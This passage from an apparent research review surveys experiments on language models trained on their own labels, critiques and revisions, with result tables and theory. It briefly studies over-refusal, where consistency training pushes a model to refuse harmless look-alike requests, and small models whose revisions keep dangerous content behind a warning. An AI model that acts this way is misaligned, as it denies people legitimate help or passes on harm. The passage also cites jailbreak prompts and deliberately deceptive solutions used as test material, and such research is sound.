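Before training, the student scored 46% on the held-out questions and 20.2% on the public tests by majority vote. Most of the improvement came from learning the teacher's solutions, with or without the agreement rule. The rule's advantage on the held-out questions was four questions out of 50, and it disappeared on the public tests when the student gave a single greedy answer. Training on full solutions mattered much more than the rule, since students trained on final answers alone fell to 10% or 12% on the held-out questions.

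The researchers suggest that some solutions work only for a reader who can repair a bad step by returning to the document, and that the agreement rule filters these out. They acknowledge that the rule cannot filter out an error most solutions share. In the mould example, it would discard the ban on bleach and keep the advice to scrub dry. The rule also needs a final answer that a program can compare, which most written advice lacks.

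*UniSD* (Jin, Wang and colleagues, 2026) instead uses agreement to weight the training. A teacher that sees the correct answer scores the student's text. The program then scores the same text with several different solved examples in view and gives it less weight if those scores vary. This raised Qwen2.5-7B's average score on six tests from 67.9% to 72.5%. Training without agreement weights, using a slowly updated average of the student as the teacher, also reached 72.5%, so the gain did not require agreement weights.

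### Correct answers that made the student worse

In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?* (Kim, Luo and colleagues, 2026), the student got worse even though all the labels were correct. The researchers first had DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, a model that reasons at length before answering, attempt 100 hard mathematics problems. Without help, it solved 30% and used words such as "wait", "perhaps" and "check" about 182 times per answer. When given a full solution, it solved 98% and used these words about 9 times per answer. Its answers shrank from about 13,000 tokens to 1,900.

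They then fine-tuned the model on 800 correct answers of one kind or the other. The table shows its scores on four sets of competition problems.

| Training data | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | AMC 2023 | MATH500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 54.8 | 37.9 | 89.1 | 92.2 |
| Correct answers written unaided | 51.0 | 40.0 | 87.7 | 90.9 |
| Correct answers written with the solution in view | 20.2 | 12.7 | 57.0 | 65.5 |

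A model that can see the solution has no reason to express doubt about a step or try another approach. The student learned to write the same way when it didn't have the solution, so it lost the habits that had let it catch its mistakes. In terms of the two brackets, the labels were nearly perfect, but on new problems the loss from imitation was larger than the gain from the labels.

To test the cause, Kim and colleagues penalised ten expressions of uncertainty during ordinary reinforcement learning. Scores fell, though by less than with self-distillation. The penalty also shortened the answers, so the experiment does not fully separate the effect of expressing less uncertainty from the effect of writing out less reasoning.

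The same style can help on narrow tasks. On chemistry questions of six recurring types, a model trained by self-distillation became more accurate while writing less. Training on 128 or fewer mathematics problems quickly raised the model's scores on those problems but lowered its scores on unfamiliar ones.

### What the student cannot recover

*Learning from Interaction Experience via Localized Context Distillation* (2026) distinguishes two ways to distil a hidden context. In *off-policy* training, the student learns from text that the teacher wrote, as in critique-and-revise. In *on-policy* training, the student writes the text, and the teacher, which sees the context, provides a probability for each next token.

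*PAST* (2026) shows how on-policy training can fail even with a perfect teacher. Suppose an answer consists of ten digits, each 0 or 1, and is correct only if they are all the same. A student that picks digits at random succeeds once in 512 attempts on average. The teacher sees the last digit of the student's attempt and repeats it ten times, so it always succeeds. But the student has not yet picked its last digit when it writes the earlier ones. From the student's position, the teacher recommends 0 and 1 equally often at every step, so the student learns nothing.

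Off-policy training would solve this puzzle, because the student would see strings made of one repeated digit and could learn to repeat whichever digit it started with. Neither kind of training can supply a fact that the prompt doesn't determine. If the hidden text specifies which of two equally common medicines a patient takes, a student without that text can be right only half the time.

In self-critique, the student misses few facts of this sort, because the principles are the same for every prompt and the model wrote both the draft and the critique itself. The student mainly lacks the computation done in the critique, and the addition experiment shows that training can sometimes replace it. But when Snell and colleagues tried to teach addition to a larger, general-purpose model in the same way, its accuracy without written working rose only from 1% to 17%.

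Hidden solutions give the teacher a much larger advantage. In *Overcoming Scaling Limits in On-Policy Self-Distillation for LLM Reasoning* (2026), a teacher with the reference solution rescued 77% of the partial answers that had gone wrong, while the student rescued 37%. With an unrelated solution, the teacher rescued only 32%, so its advantage came from the content of the reference solution. The student cannot see the solutions, so it can at best match the teacher's average over them. The paper therefore predicts that imitating such a teacher can make the student less certain of the next token. Kim and colleagues found fewer words of doubt, which is compatible with this prediction because a student can give two answers similar probabilities and still state whichever one it samples without hesitation.

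*DemoPSD* (2026) describes how the problem can develop during on-policy training. At first the student learns what the teacher's advice has in common across contexts, and its scores rise quickly. After that, the remaining training signal pushes it to associate each training prompt with its hidden answer, which doesn't help on new prompts. *DOPD* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with small early gains followed by a decline.

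Hidden context is not inherently harmful. In *Self-Boosting Vision-Language Models with Noisy Student On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026), the teacher gets a clean image and the student gets a blurred or noisy copy. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's score on held-out geometry problems rose from 33.7% to 53.7%. After training, the student gets clean images too, so it has the information that was withheld during training.

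*One Symptom, Three Levers* (2026), a critical review, proposes that information hidden from the student is riskier the more it presupposes the solution. By that standard, a general principle is fairly safe, a critique that names a fault is riskier, and a finished solution is the riskiest. Revisions can still carry traces of what the teacher read. If a revision opens with an apology for the earlier advice, the student learns to apologise for advice it never gave. Askell and colleagues worried about a related pretence, in which a model copies the manner of an honest assistant and falsely implies that it can book a flight.

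Developers can search for obvious references to information the student lacks. *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026) counts words such as "hint" and "secret information". These words became more common in the training text as training went on, but not meaningfully more common when the student worked without hints. A word count would not detect a revision that is more confident than a student without the critique has reason to be.

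## Experiments with language models trained on their own labels and revisions

Some experiments with self-made labels use only a list of questions, while others use a program to check every answer. A student's success depends less on correcting wrong labels when the labels contain more outside information.

### Searching for labels that agree

An early method, from *Large Language Models Can Self-Improve* (Jiaxin Huang and colleagues, 2022), uses majority voting. The model answers each question several times and trains on the solutions that reach its most common answer. *On-Policy Self-Training* (Sick, Hoyer and colleagues, 2026) describes how later methods turned the vote, or the model's confidence, into a reward for reinforcement learning. Because voting improves the labels before training begins, a student that learned to give the voted answer in one attempt would outperform the individual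 attempts without correcting any labels.

Voting treats each question separately, whereas *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* (Jiaxin Wen, Ankner and colleagues, 2025) also uses agreement between questions. It searches for a set of labels in which the model can easily predict each label from all the others. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) reports that fine-tuning on such labels matched fine-tuning on correct ones, but that the search is practical only for questions with a few possible answers. This result does not show whether the student was more accurate than the labels the search had found.

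Qiu and colleagues propose a theory of why such methods work. They define the *coherence* of a set of answers as

χ = log₂ P(a₁) + log₂ P(a₂ | a₁) + log₂ P(a₃ | a₁, a₂) + …

where P is the probability the model gives each answer after seeing the earlier ones. The most coherent set need not contain the most popular answer to each question. In one of their examples, 30% of people put mayonnaise on both burgers and chips. Mustard is more popular on burgers (35%) and ketchup on chips (35%), but only 17.5% of people choose that pair, so mayonnaise on both is the more coherent answer. To find coherent sets, a program picks a question, has the model answer it again with the current answers to other questions in view, and repeats.

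Their guarantee assumes that a developer has N correct labels and chooses the answers that best balance agreement with those labels against coherence. With probability 1−δ, accuracy is then at least

1 − √( (2G + 2·log₂(1/δ)) / N ), with G = −2χ* + log₂ e

where χ* is the coherence of the true answers. With 10,000 labels and δ = 1%, the guaranteed accuracy is about 80% if χ* is −100, but only 37% if χ* is −1,000. The true answers must therefore fit together well in the model's own estimation. If a model takes sarcasm literally, a set of labels that does the same may be more coherent than the truth.

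The theorem also requires correct labels, but the methods it is meant to explain do not use any. Qiu and colleagues conjecture that pretraining can replace these labels, but they have not proved it. They did prove that the best model for measuring coherence is the one closest to the process that generated the data, in the sense that it maximises a lower bound on worst-case accuracy. They caution that other methods may still do better in practice.

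In their experiment, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct repeatedly answered 100 school mathematics problems. Over 40 rounds, its accuracy rose from 24.9% to 35.6%. Accuracy in the best round of each run averaged 45.9%, but a developer would need the correct answers to identify that round. On separate questions, accuracy rose from roughly 30% to 40%. The later answers were more accurate than the drafts, but the researchers trained no weights, so there was no student model to compare with its labels. In preliminary runs, the answers sometimes narrowed to a small range, which the researchers suspect was coherent but inaccurate. They reduced the problem by drawing half of the new answers from the starting context.

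Another test suggests that coherence among solutions can reveal errors a judge would miss. GPT-5 wrote honest solutions to hard mathematics problems and others that were deliberately wrong but convincing. A judge model with 0.6 billion parameters gave the deceptive solutions higher probabilities, but when it was given related solutions together, the probabilities of the honest ones rose more. This is an easier case than self-training, because lies made up separately for each problem are unlikely to be consistent with each other, whereas a model's misconception can recur in every answer.

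### Logic puzzles without outside labels

Qi, Baby and colleagues (2026), in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning*, trained models on puzzles in which each islander either always lies or always tells the truth, and the solver has to work out which from what the islanders say. The only outside information was the puzzles and general instructions for judging and revising.

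In the simpler method, a model writes eight answers to each puzzle and judges each answer 16 times. It labels the answers it mostly accepts as preferred and those it mostly rejects as rejected. The model then trains by *direct preference optimization* (DPO), which raises the probability of preferred answers relative to rejected ones. In the revision method, the model criticises and rewrites an answer for up to four rounds. When it rejects one version and accepts the next, the two form a training pair.

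The Gemma 3 models, with 1, 4 and 12 billion parameters, were trained on puzzles with two or three islanders. The table shows the percentage of new puzzles with two to eight islanders that they solved.

| Training | 1B | 4B | 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.8 | 31.0 | 47.5 |
| The model's own verdicts, best of four thresholds | 8.4 | 40.7 | 51.1 |
| Pairs of draft and revision | 7.8 | 42.2 | 52.8 |
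| Correct verdicts on the model's answers | 12.5 | 46.6 | 53.6 |

Training on its own verdicts improved the 4B model by 31% in relative terms, while the 1B model barely changed and got worse at three of the four thresholds. The 1B model could hardly judge its own work. Shown 50 correct and 50 wrong answers, it accepted 16 of the correct ones and 15 of the wrong ones. The 4B model accepted 26 correct and 21 wrong answers, and this slight preference for correct answers was apparently still useful over many puzzles.

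Revision also introduced errors. In 100 of the 4B model's attempts at training puzzles, one round of revision fixed 27 wrong answers and made 12 correct ones wrong, raising the number correct from 59 to 74. After training, the model solved 75.8% of new puzzles of the same size at the first attempt, up from 62.0%, so the student clearly beat its drafts. Qi and colleagues did not compare the student with its revisions. Comparing 75.8% with 74% gives only weak evidence, because the 74% comes from a small sample of different puzzles. The training pairs also included only revisions the model had accepted, which were probably more accurate than average.

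Most of the improvement seems to be sharpening, meaning that the model more reliably solves puzzles it could already solve sometimes. After one round of training on its own verdicts, the 4B model solved more puzzles at the first attempt, but the share it could solve at least once in 32 attempts fell from 78.0% to 77.4%. Gains were also smaller outside the puzzles. When the 4B model trained on its verdicts on 20,000 samples from a collection of open-ended reasoning problems, its score on competition mathematics rose from 75.8% to 77.4%, and its score on school mathematics barely changed.

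### Models that write their own questions

Sick and colleagues also removed the list of questions. Given only a topic, such as abstract algebra, a model writes a question, a line of reasoning and an answer. It keeps the question only if it reaches the same answer again in a fresh context and after paraphrasing the question. The program also discards questions the student already answers correctly every time. The student then trains on-policy on the remaining questions, with a teacher that can also see the generated reasoning and answer. The teacher's weights are a slowly updated average of the student's.

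When answering without written reasoning, Gemma 4 E2B scored 37.5% on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, before training and 47.7% after seven rounds. Ordinary fine-tuning on generated answers raised the score to only 38.3%. When the model could reason first, it scored 69.9% before training and 71.1% after, so much of the gain without reasoning may come from learning to directly answer questions it could already answer by reasoning.

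The researchers also switched off the filters and replaced some of the generated answers with wrong ones.

| Answers replaced with wrong ones | Answer as the training target | Answer shown only to the teacher |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 38.8 | 42.7 |
| 25% | 38.1 | 42.1 |
| 50% | 35.4 | 41.4 |
| 75% | 33.1 | 40.8 |

A teacher that only sees a wrong answer can give it little weight, unlike a student trained to reproduce it. But in a separate test with the filters on, the score still reached 40.6% when the teacher saw no generated answer or reasoning. So when 75% of the answers were wrong, most of the method's remaining benefit may have come from learning from an averaged teacher.

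Sick and colleagues acknowledge that their filter measures consistency rather than correctness, so consistent errors still enter the training data. A model that has learned something false will usually give the same wrong answer when the question is paraphrased. The student outperformed the original model, but the researchers did not report how accurate the generated answers were, so it is unknown whether the student was also more accurate than the labels it was trained on.

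### Revisions guided by a written principle

In *Constitutional AI*, Bai and colleagues found that their student was more harmless but less helpful than the model that wrote its drafts. They did not compare the student with the revisions it was trained on. They also found that the model sometimes wrote a critique where it should have written a revision, which produced bad labels that had nothing to do with the principles. A student trained on many such labels could learn to respond to users by criticizing an answer they never saw.

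The procedure has been harder to repeat with small models. Zhang (2025), in *Constitution or Collapse?*, applied the full procedure, including the later preference training, to Llama 3-8B. Successful attacks fell by 40.8%, but the helpfulness score fell by 9.8%, and the final model showed clear signs of collapse, meaning that its output had degenerated. Zhang suggests that a small model's output may not be good enough to train on. The figures compare the trained model with the original, so they don't show whether it outperformed the revisions it was trained on, and they don't separate the effects of the supervised stage from those of the preference training.

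The instructions for revising can also put a pattern into every label. *Beyond Preferences* describes fine-tuning a Mistral model for one pass over prompts paired with revised answers. The reviser had to keep its answers short and could not refer to the draft, which should keep apologies for earlier advice out of the data. But the length rule makes brevity a strong pattern in the data, and the student will probably learn to answer briefly even when a question needs a long answer.

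### Adding a signal of correctness

He, Kaur and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Distillation Zero*, used a program that checks whether a final answer is correct. Their method has two phases:

1. **Learning to revise.** The model attempts 10,000 questions. If an attempt is correct, the program asks for a rephrasing, and if it is wrong, for a fresh start. The researchers keep about 6,000 examples in which the new answer is correct. The model learns to write the new answer after seeing the attempt, and also to write the whole sequence of attempt and new answer from the question alone.
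2. **Distilling the revisions.** The student answers 9,000 further questions once each. A frozen copy of the model from the first phase sees each answer and whether it was correct, and the student learns to match this teacher's token probabilities.

Qwen3-4B-Instruct's average score on eight mathematics and programming tests rose from 49.8% to 57.6% after the first phase and to 60.3% after the second. Training on the model's own correct answers, without revision, gave an average of 54.3%. Part of the first phase's gain may come from longer answers. The model had learned to correct itself as it wrote, which more than doubled the length of its answers on one test. In the second phase, the answers shrank to their original length and accuracy still rose.

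The table shows accuracy on the AIME 2024 problems. Before revising, the model learned whether its first attempt was correct.

| Model | First attempt | After revision |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 59.6 | 60.7 |
| After learning to revise | 66.7 | 71.7 |
| After distillation | 68.3 | 73.6 |

The distilled student's first attempts (68.3%) beat those of the untrained model and those of its own teacher. They did not beat the teacher's revisions (71.7%), which are the closest equivalent to the student's labels. The teacher had an advantage when revising because it knew whether the first attempt was correct. After the first phase, the student's first attempts also beat the untrained model's revisions, but the student had trained only on revisions that passed the check, so it had no wrong final answers to overcome.

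The untrained model gained only about one point from revising, even when told that its answer was wrong. Skipping the first phase and distilling from this model raised the average on the eight tests from 49.8% to only 51.4%.

A smaller experiment in the same paper helps show how much the check and revision each contribute. In it, He and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on Countdown, a game of combining given numbers to reach a target.

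| Training data | Correct at first attempt |
|---|---|
| None | 41.0% |
| Revisions, unchecked | 52.9% |
| First attempts that passed the check | 55.2% |
| Revisions that passed the check | 63.0% |

Training on revisions instead of first attempts adds 7.8 points when the answers are checked, and checking the revisions adds 10.1. The student trained on unchecked revisions still scored 11.9 points higher than the untrained model, so He and colleagues' conclusion that noisy revisions "actively hurt" is true only in comparison with checked data. Some of the 11.9-point gain may come from practice with the format of the game. The experiment shows that a student can do better than its first attempts without any checking. Because the paper does not give the accuracy of the unchecked revisions, we can't tell whether the student also did better than the revisions it was trained on.

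### Learning from the difference between two answers

Fine-tuning on a revision alone teaches the student to write similar answers, including their faults. Training on the draft as well shows the student how the revision changed it. In *The Delta Learning Hypothesis*, Geng, Ivison and colleagues (2025) propose that this difference can improve a model even when both answers are worse than those it already writes.

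In their simplest experiment, they counted bold section headings. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct used 5.9 headings per answer on average. Fine-tuning on answers with three headings lowered this to 4.4. DPO on pairs that preferred three headings to two raised it to 81.1, and the model turned nearly every word into a heading. Reversing the preference lowered the count to 1.1, and pairs with equal numbers of headings left it almost unchanged. A preference pair therefore indicates the direction of a change but not its size.

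The effect on general ability was much smaller. When Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct was trained on its own answers, its average on eight tests fell from 63.9 to 62.7. When it was trained to prefer those answers to ones from a 3B model, its average rose from 63.9 to 64.3. Because the preferred answers were its own, this student beat both its drafts and its labels, but only by 0.4 points. Training it to prefer the 3B model's answers instead gave an average of 63.2.

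The largest experiment started from Tülu-3-8B-SFT, an open model that scored 57.2 on average across 11 tests. Geng and colleagues trained it with DPO on pairs of answers from two small models, always marking the answer from the larger of the two as preferred.

| Preferred answers from (its own score) | Rejected answers from (its own score) | Tülu after training |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | Qwen 2.5 0.5B (34.3) | 59.3 |
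| Llama 3.2 3B (55.5) | Llama 3.2 1B (38.7) | 61.1 |
| Qwen 2.5 3B (57.5) | Qwen 2.5 1.5B (45.8) | 63.4 |

In all three cases, the student outperformed both its starting point and the models that wrote its labels. The last result is slightly higher than the 63.0 from Tülu's original preference data, for which much larger models wrote answers and GPT-4o ranked them. The preferences did not have to be right every time, since GPT-4o agreed that the larger model's answer was better in only 80.5% of the pairs.

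Geng and colleagues explain the result with linear classifiers, whose accuracy depends only on the angle between their weights and the true weights. Training on pairs moves the student, on average, along

(better teacher's weights) − (worse teacher's weights)

with both sets scaled to length 1. Suppose the true weights are (1, 0, 0), the student's are (0.8, 0.6, 0), and the teachers' are (0.6, 0, 0.8) and (0.28, 0, 0.96). The student is 79.5% accurate, and the teachers are 70.5% and 59.0% accurate. A student that imitated the better teacher perfectly would fall to 70.5%. The difference between the teachers is (0.32, 0, −0.16), which points mostly towards the truth because most of their shared error cancels. Adding it to the student's weights once raises accuracy to 83.9%. After five or six such steps, accuracy peaks at about 87%, and with endless training it falls back towards 85%.

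The theorem requires that the difference between the teachers not reinforce the student's existing mistakes too strongly. This condition usually holds when there are many features and the teachers' errors are unrelated to the student's, because random errors then point in nearly perpendicular directions. In self-revision, the errors in the draft and the revision are probably related to the student's. Geng and colleagues' experiments did not test this case, because their pairs came from different models. Qi and colleagues used drafts and revisions from one model but had no comparison group trained on the revisions alone.

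Not every difference between paired answers helps. Training Tülu to prefer a 72B model's answers to those of a 32B or 14B model made it worse. The probability of both answers in a pair fell during that training, so the researchers suspect that Tülu was unlearning good behaviour along with bad.

The mould example shows what a student might learn from pairs of drafts and revisions. The draft recommends mixing bleach with vinegar and the revision does not, so training on the pair pushes the student away from that advice. Both wrongly recommend scrubbing the mould while it is dry, so this error largely cancels, and the student keeps whatever tendency it already had. Fine-tuning on the revision alone would teach the error directly. But if the revision also says to keep no bleach in the house, that advice is part of the difference, and training on the pair could make the student give it more often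 than the revisions do.

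## Testing each condition on self-revised data

Most experiments on self-revised data compare the student with the model that wrote the drafts. We can judge whether the student is also likely to outperform the revisions it learned from by checking how well the data meet the theory's conditions. Most of the measurements come from questions with one right answer, so they are only indirect evidence about written advice.

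### From written answers to classes

The theorems on expansion and separation assume that each input has one true class and that two labels are either the same or different. Two good answers to a question about bathroom mould almost never use the same words, so if answers had to match word for word to count as the same label, even two perfect models would disagree on almost every prompt.

The simplest remedy is to have a grader mark every answer as acceptable or not. The counting argument about neighbours still works, because a consistent student that fails on one prompt also fails on its paraphrases. But the right grade is "acceptable" for every prompt, so there is only one true class and separation holds trivially. The grade also hides differences between faults. If the revision recommends mixing bleach with vinegar and the student recommends scrubbing the mould dry, both fail, so they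 count as agreeing in the theorem, even though training still pulls the student towards the revision's wording.

Alternatively, we can sort responses by what they do, such as whether they answer or refuse, or whether they repeat or avoid a particular false claim. The correct class can then differ between prompts, which makes separation a nontrivial condition. However, each way of sorting covers only one kind of fault.

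The measured share of harmful revisions also depends on which model judges them. In *Statutory AI* (Delage, Canu and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 labeled 29.5% of 1,000 revisions by Mistral 7B as harmful, while Gemini 2.5 Flash labeled 42.8% of the same revisions as harmful.

| Condition | Meaning for revisions | Does it hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Correct majority | Most revisions of each kind of prompt are acceptable | Often for harmful content; varies by task elsewhere |
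| Unpredictable errors | Attempts at the same prompt fail in different ways | Fails for many factual and reasoning errors |
| Expansion and consistency | Badly revised prompts have well-revised paraphrases, and the student treats paraphrases alike | Partly; fails where the model lacks the fact |
| Separation | Neighbouring prompts need the same kind of answer | Mostly, for checked paraphrases; unmeasured for revised data |
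| Errors hard to fit | The student cannot easily reproduce the revisions' faults | Fails for errors already in the shared weights |

### Whether most revisions are acceptable

Delage and colleagues ran Bai and colleagues' critique-and-revise loop four times on each prompt, using prompts designed to get past a model's safety training. They did not train a student. The share of answers that GPT-5 judged harmful fell from 62.3% to 14.5% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, from 57.3% to 14.9% for a Qwen model with 30 billion parameters, and from 80.6% to 29.5% for Mistral 7B. One round lowered the shares further, to 3.6%, 5.0% and 21.8%, when the model was given articles of French criminal law chosen to suit the prompt. A relevant principle may therefore help more than extra rounds, although the instructions for revising also differed.

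These averages cannot show whether the harmful revisions are spread thinly over all prompts or concentrated on a few. If they are spread thinly, a student could in principle correct them.

How much revision helps on questions with checkable answers depends heavily on the task. Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues had five models revise their answers without outside feedback in *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026). The table gives the results for Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, and its last two columns are calculated from the published shares. SAT problems ask for values that satisfy a logical formula, BBEH is a collection of hard reasoning tasks, and Humanity's Last Exam tests expert knowledge.

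| Task | Correct drafts | Correct revisions | Correct drafts spoiled | Wrong drafts repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAT problems | 60.7% | 82.9% | 0.7% | 58% |
| BBEH, open answers | 38.2% | 43.4% | 25% | 24% |
| BBEH, multiple choice | 42.0% | 47.8% | 23% | 27% |
| Humanity's Last Exam, multiple choice | 16.5% | 23.5% | 52% | 19% |

A model can check a SAT solution line by line, so it rarely changes a correct one to a wrong one. On the other tasks, most revisions were still wrong. A stronger model, Gemini 3 Pro Preview, got 82.3% of the open BBEH questions right after revising. It made only 0.5% of its correct drafts wrong but corrected only about 9% of its wrong ones, so nearly all its wrong revisions came from drafts that were already wrong before the critique.

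Han, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Stitch in Time Saves Nine*, report that prompting a model to refine its own answers makes performance worse, but their results are mixed. For Qwen3-8B, refinement lowered accuracy on competition mathematics from 80.2% to 73.0% but raised it on reading comprehension from 71.2% to 80.8%. Its summaries also became more similar to reference summaries, with the similarity score rising from 36.3 to 50.2. Its average score over ten tasks rose from 60.9 to 65.0.

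Revising a longer document creates more opportunities for error. In *FilingLoop* (2026), AI agents revised company filings in response to requests, and between 4.5% and 5.8% of the tasks ended with at least one harmful edit. An agent could make the requested change correctly and still add an unsupported claim elsewhere. Critics also miss many flaws. In *RPCBench* (2026), 11 models detected only about half of the flawed premises in users' requests for recommendations, though they usually correctly located the flaws they did detect.

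### Errors that come back on every attempt

As in label-noise theory, a student can recover from faults in its training data if, for every kind of prompt it can distinguish, good answers are more common than any single fault. Recovery is difficult when the same fault appears in nearly every attempt.

Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, measured how often two wrong answers from one model to the same question match. If a model gives five wrong answers and four are identical, two drawn at random have a (4 × 3)/(5 × 4), or 60%, chance of matching. Two Qwen3 models answered each question eight times with written reasoning and eight times without it. On four-option science questions, their wrong answers matched 74% to 77% of the time with reasoning and 61% to 65% without it. Random choices among the three wrong options would match 33% of the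 time. On open-ended mathematics problems, the figures were 49% to 51% with reasoning and 30% to 38% without it.

Reasoning also made errors rarer. The share of questions that a model answered wrongly more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%, averaged over five tests and both models. This share is roughly an upper limit on ε, the share of inputs whose most common label is wrong, because the right answer can be the most common one without being a majority. A critique is a form of written reasoning, so it may likewise make bad revisions rarer but harder to average out.

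Self-criticism is least reliable on the errors a model repeats. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) looked for questions on which a model's most likely answer and 15 sampled answers were all wrong in the same way. These errors were about as common in larger models as in smaller ones, or slightly more common, while other errors were much rarer in larger models. The researchers also asked models whether their own answers were true. On science questions, Llama-3.1-8B rated a right answer above a wrong one 76% of the time when its errors varied, but only 63% when it repeated them.

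Varying the procedure makes some models less likely to repeat the same errors. In *From Apparent Search Gains to Selection Failures* (2026), Qwen3.5-9B's most common plan for a task was often wrong, and a repeat run produced the same wrong plan in 24 of 25 cases. Generating plans in a different way still produced the same wrong plan in 14 of 15 cases for Qwen3.5-9B, but in only 5 of 22 for GPT-4o-mini. Drawing a new principle for each revision might therefore vary one model's errors but not another's.

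Some repeated errors come from the format of a question rather than from what the model has learned about the subject. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (2026) reports that GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong in every independent run on 28% of the cases from a set of science questions. When the researchers shuffled the answer options, its accuracy fell from 46% to 39%, which suggests that an option's position influenced some of its choices.

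Revised text can have recurring faults too. Chacón Menke and Tan (2025), in *How Effective Is Constitutional AI in Small LLMs?*, removed the refusal behaviour of four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters, then had them critique and revise their answers to 90 harmful prompts. Gemma-2 and Qwen2.5 mostly failed because they did not identify the harm in their critiques, and some critiques included ways to improve the harmful answer. Llama 3.1 often identified the harm, but its revision added a warning and kept the dangerous content. A student trained on many such revisions would probably learn to do the same.

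### Paraphrases as neighbours

If a model answers one wording of a question wrongly and another correctly, the correct answer could help a student fix the wrong one. In *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026), Faghih, Cheng and colleagues tested 13 models on paraphrased questions, taking each model's most likely answer. Average accuracy usually changed by less than 5 points, but some models gave conflicting answers for up to 47% of the groups of paraphrases.

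The same group's later paper, *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026), calls a question *reliable* if a model answers every wording of it correctly, *brittle* if it answers only some correctly, and *absent* if it answers none correctly. Expansion requires wrong answers to have correct neighbours, which is true for brittle questions but not for absent ones. For the typical model, 55% of questions about common misconceptions were brittle, as were 20% to 24% of mathematics and tool-use questions. On SimpleQA, a test of obscure facts, only 6% were brittle and most were absent.

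We can also use the earlier paper's results to estimate how much a perfectly consistent student could gain. Suppose the student gives every wording in a group the teacher's most common outcome for that group. The table compares the teacher's average accuracy over all wordings with that student's accuracy.

| Teacher | School mathematics | Common misconceptions | Obscure facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.7 → 93.6 | 73.7 → 75.1 | 37.4 → 38.4 |
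| GPT-4o | 89.2 → 93.2 | 55.8 → 56.3 | 17.4 → 16.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | 87.0 → 91.6 | 49.9 → 50.8 | 2.0 → 1.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 80.0 → 83.8 | 28.8 → 26.8 | 1.0 → 0.9 |

In mathematics, consistency would remove between 20% and 40% of the errors. On factual questions it would remove few or none, and it can turn a minority of right answers into wrong ones. These results come from answering questions rather than revising text, but a model that revises its own factual claims draws on the same knowledge.

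A student also has to be consistent, and models trained in the usual way often are not. When Faghih and colleagues sampled answers from Qwen3-8B on common misconceptions, two answers to the same wording differed in correctness 6.6% of the time, and answers to two different wordings 17.2% of the time. At that rate, Lang and colleagues' upper bound on the share of inputs where a student is not η-robust exceeds 100% when η is 10%, so it guarantees nothing. Fine-tuning on revisions does not reward consistency, so a student would probably need paraphrased prompts in its training data to become consistent.

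Models' conduct may be more stable than their knowledge. *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026) reports no statistically reliable change in four models' choices when the researchers paraphrased 262 prompts about whom or what to protect. But it compares average rates, which can stay the same even when individual answers change in opposite directions.

Sick and colleagues filter out questions whose answers change under paraphrase. This removes errors that appear only in some wordings, which neighbouring examples could correct, and keeps those that the model repeats in every wording.

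### Similar prompts that need opposite answers

Separation fails when neighbouring prompts need different kinds of answer. For example, a question about which cleaning products to keep apart is worded much like one about which to combine to poison someone. If the two count as neighbours, training for consistency penalises a student that answers the first and refuses the second, and the student can avoid the penalty by refusing both. We would expect this failure to cause *over-refusal*, the refusal of harmless requests that sound dangerous.

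Restricting neighbourhoods to checked paraphrases avoids most of the problem. In Faghih and colleagues' later study, human annotators agreed with the automatic check for whether two wordings meant the same thing on about 97% to 98% of pairs. A small error rate can still matter under Wei and colleagues' strict definition, where one bad variation makes an input fail. If each paraphrase had an independent 2.5% chance of changing the meaning, about 18% of prompts with eight paraphrases would have at least one bad one. The failure rate for separation would be lower, since many changes of meaning don't change which kind of answer is right.

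Grouping prompts into neighbourhoods by how similar they look to a model is riskier. RPCBench includes matched pairs of requests, one sound and one with a flawed premise. The models objected to 0.55% of the sound requests and 49.45% of the flawed ones, so they treated about half of the flawed requests as if they were sound.

Over-refusal tests such as XSTest contain safe prompts that resemble unsafe ones. The student's refusal rate on these prompts measures its mistakes, not separation. To estimate separation, a developer would check how often the chosen definition of a neighbourhood links a safe prompt to an unsafe one. Published tests of critique-and-revise rarely include safe prompts. Delage and colleagues used only adversarial prompts, so their tests don't measure how often revising spoils the answer to a harmless question. While writing their instructions, Chacón Menke and Tan found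 that their models flagged and changed harmless answers until the instructions listed the kinds of harm and asked for a refusal only "if necessary".

### Errors the student already makes

The guarantees for weak-to-strong generalization rely on a student that cannot fit its teacher's mistakes, or cannot fit them without making other mistakes. A student that shares its teacher's weights is less likely to meet this condition. If a false claim comes from the weights, the student is likely to make that claim before training starts, and training on revisions that repeat the claim does nothing to correct it.

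A few good revisions are not enough, because the gradients from the bad ones can cancel theirs. Suppose a student gives a false claim a probability of 0.9 and the truth 0.1. A revision that states the truth pushes the student towards it by 0.9, while one that repeats the claim pushes it away by 0.1. If 10 out of every 100 revisions are right, the total push is equal in both directions (10 × 0.9 = 90 × 0.1), and the student's probabilities don't change.

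Short training can limit the errors that a critique introduces. The ban on keeping bleach in the house came from one mistaken critique, and the student may not have been inclined to give that advice. It has to learn the ban from the revisions, so a short training run can leave it partly unlearned, especially if few revisions contain it. Short training cannot remove a mistake that the student had from the start, and it does not always prevent new ones. Burns and colleagues saw students learn new mistakes within a single pass.

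A student from another model family would share fewer of the teacher's errors. Among the questions on which Qwen2.5-14B repeated one wrong answer every time, Llama-3.1-70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6%. Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found more overlap, but they measured it differently, counting only multiple-choice questions that both models got wrong, each with three wrong options. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models chose the same wrong option on 60% of these questions on average, compared with 33% by chance. On a larger leaderboard, models with the same developer or architecture agreed on more of their errors, as did more accurate models.

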